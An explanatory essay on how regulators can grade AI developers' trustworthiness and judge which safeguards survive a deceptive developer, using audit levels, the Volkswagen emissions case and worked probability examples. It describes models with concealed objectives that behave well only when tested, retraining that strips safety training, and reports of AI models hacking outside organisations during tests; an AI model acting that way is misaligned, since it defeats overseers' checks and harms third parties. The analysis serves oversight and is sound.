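# Matching AI safeguards to how far the developer can be trusted

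## The two assumptions about the developer

AI safeguards are measures to stop an AI system from doing harm, or to find out in time that it might. Some are technical, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Others are organisational or legal, such as an outside audit or a licence. Nearly all of them depend at some point on the company that builds the system, because it trains the model, runs most of the tests and writes up the results. Regulators, auditors, insurers and large buyers therefore have to decide how far they trust the company before they can judge whether its safeguards are enough.

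The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and holds its weights, including the people who direct it. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, many billions of them in a large model. They determine how the model responds, and anyone with a copy can run the model or retrain it. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to adjust the weights. A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what means. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the threat models common among major developers: their products helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and AI automating AI research itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, or of the organisation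 that runs it, and distinguishes it from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing. Most readers would see this figure in a model card, which developers usually publish with a new model and which has become their main way of disclosing safety evaluations. If the developer is honest, the figure is evidence about the model, though imperfect, because the testers may have written requests that were too easy and a determined attacker will try harder than they did. A better test can fix these measurement problems.

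If the developer is not honest, the figure is evidence only of what the developer chose to report. The figure could be true and still mislead, because the developer could have left out the requests that got through, tested a more cautious version than the one it sells, or run the test a dozen times and published only the best result.

A little probability shows how quickly doubt about the developer reduces the value of the number. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the model is safe and that it is unsafe. Suppose an honest test gives a result this good nine times in ten for a safe model and one time in ten for an unsafe one. The report then multiplies the odds on safety by nine, which puts the probability of safety at 90%. Now add a chance *q* that the developer would publish "99%" whatever the test found. The multiplier becomes

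(0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*) / (0.1(1 − *q*) + *q*)

With *q* at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.92/0.28, or about 3.3, and the probability of safety drops to about 77%. Even a perfect test, which every safe model passes and every unsafe model fails, gives a multiplier of only 1/*q*, here 5, and more testing by the same developer cannot raise it above that. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that dishonest developers are no likelier than honest ones to have unsafe models, which is generous.

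According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers run their own risk assessments before deployment to decide when a model needs additional safeguards. The results can therefore determine whether a developer uses the other safeguards at all.

The two readings of the 99% rest on different assumptions about the developer. The honest-developer assumption is that the developer is trying to make the system safe and tells the truth about it, though it may make mistakes. The adversarial-developer assumption is that the developer *may* conceal, deceive or deliberately build in harmful behaviour. A regulator can work from the adversarial assumption without accusing the developer of any of this, just as a shop can count its tills each evening without accusing its cashiers of theft.

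### Wanting safety and telling the truth

The word "honest" combines two assumptions about the developer, that it wants a safe result and that it reports truthfully. Either can be true without the other, so there are four combinations.

A developer can want safety and report truthfully. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it applied stricter protections than it had used before. It said that testing had found no definitive evidence of the dangerous capabilities in question, but that it could not rule out that further testing would. The company appears to have accepted an extra burden and been open about its uncertainty. Such a developer can still be wrong, so it needs outsiders to check its work. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States whose pre-release testing found safety problems that developers then fixed.

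Other developers may want safety but not be fully honest. For example, a company's safety team might find a serious flaw a week before launch, and its managers might leave the flaw out of the model card to avoid losing a contract, even though they intend to fix it and believe they can. Theranos, the blood-testing company, arguably belongs in this group. It seems to have wanted a machine that worked, and it told investors that it had one when it did not. Withholding information does not by itself put a developer in this group. Some developers withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons because publishing them would help attackers.

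A developer can also be candid about a harmful purpose. An arms manufacturer may build a model to find and attack targets and describe it accurately to the ministry that buys it. A start-up may advertise a chatbot that refuses nothing. Their test results may be good evidence, and the outsider has to decide whether to allow the product.

Another kind of developer does not want a safe result and hides this. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut the pollution while the test ran. The AI equivalent would be a model with a concealed objective, a goal that someone deliberately trained into it and hid from its users and examiners. Such a model could behave perfectly whenever the input looked like an evaluation.

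Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as precedents for what can happen when executives hold concentrated power without accountability. These cases show that large companies do deceive regulators and investors, sometimes for years. None of the three built AI models, so the cases don't show how often AI developers do the same.

Keeping the two questions apart matters because the remedies differ. If a developer means well but misreports, the regulator needs evidence from a source the developer does not control. A candid developer with bad aims already provides the evidence, so the regulator needs the power to say no.

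It also matters who has the bad aims. Banerjee and Aarne count a company's own staff among those who might corrupt a model. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business need and influence internal reviews. If a chief executive has a model trained to serve their own private interests, the developer is hostile, because the developer includes the people who direct it. But if a junior researcher does this without the company's knowledge, the company is a victim and has good reason to help with the search.

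### Harm by design and harm by mistake

The distinction between deliberate and accidental harm predates chatbots. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted dangerous systems into eight categories, by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by which of four causes was responsible: someone's purpose, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system makes to itself. For example, a badly weighted goal is a mistake before deployment, and a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a running machine belongs to the surroundings after deployment.

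Most safety research at the time dealt with poor design. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, held that malevolent design was the more important problem. His main reason is sound. Someone who sets out to build a dangerous system can include every flaw that other people produce by accident, so a defence against deliberate harm has to cover accidental flaws as well. He added that sceptics who attribute AI danger to side effects of a particular implementation have no answer to a system built to be dangerous.

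His argument supports the claim that deliberate harm is the hardest kind to defend against, but it does not establish how likely such harm is. His "on purpose" column also covers much more than hostile developers. It includes hackers, criminals, armies and a saboteur with access to the building ("even janitor"). The scheme has no place for what a developer reports about its system. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of AI risks, nevertheless used the scheme as the starting framework for its own classification of causes.

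*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts in the way its developer intended. Better alignment in this sense reduces accidents, because the system is less likely to pursue goals that nobody chose. It also reduces misuse by customers, as long as the developer disapproves of the misuse and has trained the model accordingly. But it offers no protection from the developer. If the "principal", the party whose intentions the system follows, wants to do harm, alignment makes the system better at it. Even a malicious principal hesitates to use a system that might cause a catastrophic accident, and alignment removes that deterrent. The paper calls this the bad principal problem and treats it separately from failures of alignment.

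Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make the same point in *Misalignment or misuse?* about hypothetical future systems that surpass people at all or virtually all intellectual work. A person can use such a system to seize power only if it reliably does what that person wants. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but argue that alignment methods without this effect are possible in principle.

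Developers probably fall between good and bad intent more often than at either extreme. A developer may collect most of the profit from releasing a system but bear only part of the damage if something goes badly wrong. If the system is very unsafe, the developer holds it back out of self-interest. If it is very safe, release benefits both the developer and society. Between these levels is a range where release is worth the risk for the developer but not for society, which Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Outsiders have reason to want a veto in this range even if the developer is sincere about safety and truthful in every report.

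A developer's threat model can leave out the developer itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm and group risks partly by which actor has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. They define both as harm "against the intent of the developer", so a developer that intends harm falls under neither. They say their risk areas are not exhaustive, and we can hardly expect a company to treat itself as the adversary in its own safety plan. But a regulator who adopts such a plan as a checklist also adopts its assumption that the developer is honest.

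### A simple sorting of safeguards

Safeguards can be roughly sorted by the assumption they suit. Those against mistakes include evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Those against hostility include outside audits, compute governance (rules and records for the chips that train models), security for model weights, and hardware that can prove what a chip has run.

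The sorting makes some sense. A hostile developer who uses RLHF gets a model that serves that developer better. When Guest and colleagues discuss bad principals, their proposals come mostly from the list of safeguards against hostility: licences for developing powerful systems, control over access to large computing clusters, and tight security around weights.

It needs correction, because several of the safeguards listed against a hostile developer also depend on trusting the developer. Audits are the clearest example. Brundage and colleagues distinguish error, an unintentional misstatement, from fraud, which is intentional deception, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on representations, which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. An audit at that level may catch errors but is much less likely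 to catch fraud. Only the top two levels aim to detect deliberate deception, and in January 2026 they judged the highest, AAL-4, infeasible. A buyer who hears that a model "passed an audit" therefore learns little without knowing the level.

Compute records have the same weakness, although a figure for training compute looks like hard physical evidence. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use largely on trust, so a developer could leave a training run out of its declaration and still pass the audit.

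Weight security is on the list of safeguards against hostility for a different reason, which is to stop outsiders. According to research that Guest and colleagues cite, an outsider with a copy of the weights, a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers could largely strip the safety features from a large language model. Securing the weights prevents this but does not restrain the developer, who already has them. Hardware proofs shift some of the trust to whoever made and installed the chips, and a tampered supply chain can defeat even an AAL-3 audit.

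The list of methods against mistakes errs in the other direction. An evaluation that outsiders design and run on the deployed model requires far less trust in the developer than the same evaluation run by the developer on a model it chooses. Who does the checking and what access they have often matter more than which list the method is on.

This suggests an order of work for a regulator or buyer choosing safeguards. The first step is to judge the developer on five grades of trust, from candid and competent down to hostile, which fit real companies better than two. The second is to identify which of the developer's statements, records and machines each safeguard relies on without checking. The third is to weigh what it would take to close those gaps. Checks that presume deception require more money, time and access to secrets than checks that presume good faith, and they burden honest developers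 too.

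## Judging how far a developer can be trusted

A grade of trust is an estimate of what a developer would do if it had something to hide. It applies to the organisation, so it carries over from one model to the next. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American law on the most advanced AI should target large developers rather than particular models, partly because the technical measures used to single out risky models quickly go out of date. They don't propose grading companies by honesty, but they put the number of such developers in the United States at five to ten, which is few enough for a regulator to keep a file on each.

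### The five grades

A candid and competent developer tests its models thoroughly, publishes unfavorable results and admits what it does not know. It has little to hide beyond trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them fits this grade. More than nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

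A candid but careless developer tells the truth as far as it knows, but its reports can still be wrong because it tests badly or overlooks its own mistakes. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it found in 2024 that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A more serious case came in July 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced that its model Claude had hacked three outside organisations.

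A selective developer makes true statements but leaves out damaging facts, such as failed tests and incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. Google may have done this in 2026. KTVU reports that in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. The delay could also mean that Google was slow to find out what Gemini had done.

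Some developers are honest on most subjects but lie about one or two where the truth would cost them money. Volkswagen, which rigged its emissions tests, is the standard example from another industry. An inspector who checked only the brakes on those cars would have found nothing wrong and might have trusted the company as a result.

A hostile developer intends harm or deliberately builds harmful behaviour into its product, and hides that purpose. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments around the world. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. No comparable case at a large AI developer appears to have come to light.

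Anthropic supplied the examples for two of these grades, and a company can easily earn different grades on different subjects. Separate grades for a developer's test results, incident reports, promises and account of the computing it uses are more useful than one overall grade.

### Why companies break rules

In a 1984 essay on the "criminology of the corporation", the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three views that regulators have of companies that break rules. In the first, the company is an amoral calculator, which breaks a rule whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty will cost. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Battle for our Souls*, show that even a large penalty can be a weak deterrent. A million-dollar fine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imposed costs the company $1,000 on average. A regulator who faces such a company has to inspect often and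 punish heavily.

The second picture is the political citizen, a company that normally obeys the law but resists rules it considers unreasonable. The regulator has to explain the rule, listen to the objection and sometimes change it. The third is the organisationally incompetent company, which intends to comply but fails because managers do not supervise or nobody keeps track of what the law requires. It needs advice and better procedures more than fines. Kagan and Scholz thought each picture fits some violations, so a regulator who believes in only one will mishandle the rest.

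The three pictures help in choosing a response, but they do not correspond exactly to the grades. An incompetent company is usually candid but careless, and a calculator will be selective or deceptive when it benefits from doing so. A political citizen may be fully candid, because it argues against the rule in public. None of the three is hostile. A hostile developer, which wants the harm for its own sake, may accept a fine that would stop a calculator, so the regulator needs the power to prevent the act.

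Arlen and Kornhauser, both law professors at New York University, also doubt that most wrongdoing is calculated. They cite psychological research finding that people make most ethical decisions by quick intuition, and that they tend to act in their own interest unless something around them reminds them of the rule. A manager who drops a bad result from a model card may never have decided to deceive anyone. This makes carelessness harder to distinguish from selective reporting, and it means that having sincere staff does little to guarantee honest reporting.

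Arlen and Kornhauser state that corporate crime occurs regularly, and they cite Eugene Soltes's 2019 article *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* for evidence of frequent violations at three "average" public companies. Three companies are a very small sample, and the count of violations doesn't show how many involved lying to a regulator about safety. Still, it suggests that misconduct can be common even when prosecutions are rare. A regulator with no other evidence about a developer should therefore allow some chance that it would publish a good test result whatever the test found, but the evidence doesn't support starting from the assumption that the developer is hostile.

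### A developer is more than one actor

The people inside a developer can want different things. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised. The researchers prevailed that time, but the sales staff might have prevailed at another time. The developer's grade depends on which group usually decides and on whether the losing side can tell anyone outside.

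A single employee can also act against the company, and even a candid developer may be unable to prevent this. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

Legal systems differ on whose conduct counts as the company's. Arlen and Kornhauser explain that American federal law can hold a company criminally liable for any crime an employee commits in the course of the job. Most other countries limit liability to crimes by the board or senior managers, or to companies without an effective compliance programme. When grading a developer's trustworthiness, it is more useful to ask who could change a finding before outsiders see it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one other officer have the final say on the company's reports about risk. But the company promises to show the uncensored reports to its regular staff,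 so if the chief executive misled the public, many employees who had read the originals could notice.

Governments can also put pressure on developers. A state that can threaten a developer, or secretly own it, as happened with Crypto AG, may make a candid company deceptive without replacing any of its staff. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy followed a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which wanted to keep using Claude, but the Pentagon is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, since Karnofsky had already been pushing for it for about a year.

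Competition changes a developer's behavior more slowly. A company that reports fully while it leads the field may stop when a rival overtakes it and every admission drives customers away. A regulator should therefore grade a developer again when it loses its lead, changes its leadership, sells shares to the public or takes a large government contract.

### Evidence for a grade

A regulator can start by asking what the developer would gain by hiding something. The gain is largest where an honest finding would trigger an expensive duty, such as delaying a model's release because a test shows it has passed a danger threshold. In an unusually frank insider account, Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's earlier policy there was an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. His account also supports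 a change that he led, so he had a reason to stress the pressure. Even so, a regulator can use it to decide which results to check first.

A developer's record of keeping its promises also matters, and the costly promises deserve most of the weight. Anthropic promised reports on the risk that its more capable models might sabotage its work, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also built the stricter protections that its policy required for models that might help to make biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. Both count in its favour. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, could recall only one exception to the rule that they abandon costly safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". He was relying on memory, and checking his claim would mean comparing each promise with the text in force at the time. Anthropic alone published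 eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. A promise that is not yet due, such as OpenAI's pledge to admit embedded evaluators, is little evidence so far.

Incidents show how a developer handles bad news. The regulator should record how soon the developer disclosed the incident, how much it disclosed and whether it could have stayed silent. The 2026 incidents that KTVU lists differ most on the last point. Hugging Face, a start-up that OpenAI's system had broken into, detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. OpenAI could therefore have concealed its own role, but not the break-in. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records, which is better evidence of candour. However, it announced them nine days after OpenAI's admission, when every developer could expect to be asked about similar incidents, and it did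 not name the organisations involved. Google, as described above, spoke after a newspaper had asked.

Finally, the value of a developer's report as evidence of honesty depends on whether anyone outside could have caught a lie. A developer that reports truthfully to people with their own copy of the evidence may be honest or merely prudent, and the regulator cannot tell which. If nobody could have checked, the regulator does not even know that the report was true. The most informative cases are those in which the developer volunteered something damaging to itself that it could have kept secret. These cases are rare, so most files will contain few of them.

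### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is a good test of this method, because the company broke with an earlier promise and said so openly. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold the model back. From October 2024, the policy also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of ability without equivalent ones.

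The new version dropped the general pledge to pause and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short. In place of the pledge, the company publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version did not weaken any protection already in place.

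Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and says that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for a single company. Karnofsky's point about pressure is that a company that promises to stop if it finds danger has a motive not to find it. This further reason is probably the most interesting one for a regulator.

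The change seems to count against Anthropic's reliability (whether a developer does what it said it would do) more than its candour (whether its statements of fact are true and complete). A company that announces it is withdrawing a promise has become less reliable, but it has told the truth about the withdrawal. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave the commercial reason fairly openly, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

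The critics reply that Anthropic's candour came late. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanks the company for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it still broke them after people had relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He agrees that Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable policy, but thinks it should still be held accountable for breaking its promise.

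Anthropic's defenders have a partial answer, which is that the policy always allowed revisions and the escape clause was there to read. Evan Hubinger, an employee whose earlier defence of the policy the critics quote, says he had described where the lines were and had not claimed they could never move. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that much of the early text and many staff statements made the commitments look far firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement. He says staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, thirteen months before the public learned of it.

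That last detail counts most against the company's candour. Thomas says no formal decision existed then, and companies discuss many policies they never adopt. But outsiders kept relying on a pledge that people inside the company were reconsidering. It is fair to call Anthropic candid about the change itself but selective, for a year or more, about how firm the pledge was. The episode is not evidence that its test results are false.

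In one respect, the new arrangement is harder to check than a fixed line, which let outsiders point out when the company had crossed it. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, liked the new reports but, according to Engadget, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund, who came round to a fairly favourable view, also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out. The policy requires outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed important information from the public report. In April 2026 Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request such a review.

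In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down without a pledge that required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of the next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the step as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. In the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost. Six weeks is short, and Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The delay improves Anthropic's record somewhat, but it does not show that the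 company would accept a long pause that investors disliked.

### Mistakes in both directions

When an AI model breaks into another company during a test, the harm looks the same whether someone set up the test badly or wanted the break-in, so a regulator can easily mistake carelessness for malice. If the regulator treats every admitted blunder as bad faith, the developer that searched 141,000 test runs fares worse than one that never looked, which discourages other developers from looking. Arlen and Kornhauser argue that companies should be liable for their employees' misconduct but should fare better if they report it themselves.

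One way to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones is to look at the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is and sometimes less. If a developer's mistakes nearly always make its model look safer, or always favour an early launch, the regulator should suspect more than carelessness. Anthropic's shortfalls in 2024 point in both directions. The missing techniques could have made its models look less capable than they were, but the company said it used the three-day delay to draw out more of the models' ability.

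The opposite mistake is to take a good reputation as proof. The more likely outsiders are to discover a problem, the more a clean record counts as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer in ten is hiding a serious flaw, and that outsiders have a one in five chance of discovering a hidden flaw within a year. After a year without a scandal, the chance that a particular developer is hiding a flaw has fallen only from 10% to about 8%. If outsiders have a four in five chance of discovering it, the figure falls to about 2%. Two developers with equally clean reputations can therefore deserve different grades if only one lets outsiders see its records, because outsiders would be more likely to have found a flaw there.

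## Finding out what each safeguard takes on trust

A developer's grade tells a regulator how likely deception is. The regulator also needs to know which safeguards would still work if the developer did deceive. Five questions about each safeguard help to find out:

1. Who operates it?
2. Who supplies the evidence that it works?
3. Who can switch it off or weaken it?
4. Who sees the result before anyone can edit it?
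5. Who can act on the result, for instance by stopping a release?

A safeguard works against a hostile developer only to the extent that other people control and check it. For example, when a filter blocks customers' requests for help with weapons, the developer runs the filter, measures how often it works, can turn it off for a favoured customer, reads the logs and decides what to do about failures. The filter may stop nearly every criminal who tries the product, but it does nothing to stop a developer that wants a weapon built.

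One bad answer can be enough to defeat a safeguard, so counting the good answers is the wrong way to score it. For example, outside testers may run excellent tests and report to a regulator that can ban the product, but their work is of little use if the developer gave them a different model from the one it sells.

The table applies the questions to eight common safeguards. The answers describe the usual arrangements, and a law or contract can change several of them.

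| Safeguard | Who operates it | Who supplies the evidence | Who can switch it off | Who sees the result | Who can act on it | What survives a hostile developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nothing |
| Internal evaluations | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, then readers of what it publishes | Developer | Nothing |
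| Red-teaming by outsiders | Outside testers | Testers, using a model the developer picks | Developer | Testers and developer; others if the contract allows | Developer | A little, if the testers can publish |
| Audit with limited access | Auditor | Mostly the developer's staff | Developer, by refusing access | Auditor and developer; others get a summary | Developer; buyers and insurers who rely on the audit | Very little |
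| Audit with deep access | Auditor | Auditor, from the developer's systems and records | Developer, unless a law or contract guarantees access | Auditor and developer; sometimes an oversight body | Developer; a regulator with legal powers | Much, within what the auditor can reach |
| Weight security | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nothing, though it can stop thieves |
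| Compute reporting | Developer | Developer | Developer | Whoever receives the declaration | A regulator with legal powers | Very little, unless someone checks the total |
| Hardware attestation | Chips in the developer's data centre | Chips, with the chipmaker vouching for them | Developer, by using other machines | Anyone able to check the signature | Whoever made the proof a condition | Proof of a narrow fact |

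RLHF and internal evaluations are the easy cases, because they rely on the developer in nearly every respect. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, its members usually test a model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards if they find any, assess the safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may help with the assessment, but the developer makes the final judgement. The Forum also acknowledges that retraining on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. A good result therefore applies only to the copy of the model that was tested.

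Outsiders can do red-teaming, but according to Brundage and colleagues, those doing assessments at the end of 2025 usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the company's goodwill for access. Developers that gave access to private information could substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what was published. Some model documentation did not name the outside testers. A hostile developer can ignore a critical report if nobody else will read it.

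The audits differ on the second question. In a short audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors accept company statements "largely at face value" and, according to Brundage and colleagues, cannot detect any intentional concealment. Like RLHF and internal evaluations, this audit relies on the developer being honest. It is still useful when the developer is candid but careless, because it can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork.

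An audit with deep access relies less on trust in the developer because the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly. The developer can still refuse access to some of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal against the company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors already do.

A developer's own compute declaration also belongs with the safeguards that depend on the developer being honest, unless someone with independent records of the chips can check the total. For weight security, the answer to all five questions is the developer, which isn't a flaw because the measure is meant to stop thieves.

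Hardware attestation is harder to classify because it removes only some of the need to trust the developer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for users who have only a developer's word that its AI agent runs behind a guardrail, a program meant to keep the agent's behaviour safe. A protected part of the computer signs a statement that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the agent's response. Any user can check the signature, so they don't have to trust the developer about whether the guardrail ran. But Jin, Duan and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could deliberately get around the guardrail while it runs, so users could verify that it ran and still be wrong to believe the agent is safe.

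### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Emissions testing of Volkswagen's diesel cars is the best-documented example of a safeguard that worked only while the manufacturer was honest. The company admitted most of what follows in the statement of facts it agreed on with the U.S. Department of Justice in January 2017.

A manufacturer needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and also needed approval from the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to sell it in California. The manufacturer applied with its own test results, a description of the car's emission controls and a signed statement. The test used a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen therefore ran the test, supplied the evidence and knew in advance exactly how the car would have to perform.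 The regulators saw the result and could refuse the certificate, but they had no reason to.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market when their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and attract enough buyers. The engineers wrote software that recognised the published test schedule, so that the emission controls worked properly during a test but did much less on the road. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting that November a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

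The discovery came from a study with a different purpose. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, and it commissioned West Virginia University to test three cars sold in the United States. According to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, the award was about $69,000 and the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

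For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five Californian routes, through cities, along highways and up and down a mountain. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Because the BMW mostly complied, it was harder to blame the other cars' results on the instruments or on diesel engines in general.

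The two Volkswagens also went through the standard test on rollers at CARB's own laboratory. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, well under the limit of about 0.04. The laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but it did not expose the cheating because it followed the published schedule, which the software recognised as a test. The university exposed the gap in emissions by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

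Even so, the road measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars, and high emissions on the road can have innocent causes. Volkswagen offered regulators several such explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes more than 18 months of misleading answers.

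The outside measurements gave the regulators grounds for suspicion, but it took two further things to get an explanation. The regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which gave Volkswagen something to lose by stalling. Then, on 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from supervisors and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating about two weeks later.

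A less famous part of the story is probably more useful to an auditor. In January 2015, while questioning Volkswagen about its smaller engines, CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models with larger diesel engines until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that designed those engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi's staff gave a presentation on 24 March saying that the engines did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. The larger engines also contained a defeat device, the legal term for equipment of this kind. CARB had accepted the company's word as evidence when it already had good reason to doubt the company.

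The case also shows that an outside firm isn't always independent. Volkswagen worked on the software with a Berlin engineering company in which it owned half the shares and was the largest customer. Shortly before the admission, Volkswagen employees asked people at that company to delete documents, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of their own. Volkswagen later recovered many of them. An auditor who plans to read a developer's records after something goes wrong should find out who could delete them before then.

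By then the company had sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States. Some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed it.

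For AI, the closest equivalent to the road test is a test of the model that customers actually use, with content and timing the developer cannot foresee. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the auditor's tests. However, outsiders cannot buy and test a model that a developer keeps for internal use, in the way that anyone could buy a Jetta and measure its exhaust. AI also lacks a single measure, like grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, that would show a model to be dangerous.

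### The value of a clean result

A clean audit, like a clean reputation, is stronger evidence when a problem would have been more likely to come to light. Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm, and a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is concealing something serious. Among 1,000 such developers, 100 would be concealing something and 900 would not.

An audit that catches concealment 10% of the time exposes 10 of the 100. The other 90 get a clean result, and so do all 900 honest developers. The chance that a developer with a clean result is concealing something is therefore

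90 / (90 + 900) ≈ 9.1%

An audit that catches concealment 70% of the time misses only 30:

30 / (30 + 900) ≈ 3.2%

More generally, if *p* is the probability of concealment before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Both detection rates are hypothetical. If an AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment, its detection rate is zero and a clean result leaves the probability at 10%. The press release announcing the result could look the same in all three cases, so a buyer should ask the auditor what the audit would have missed.

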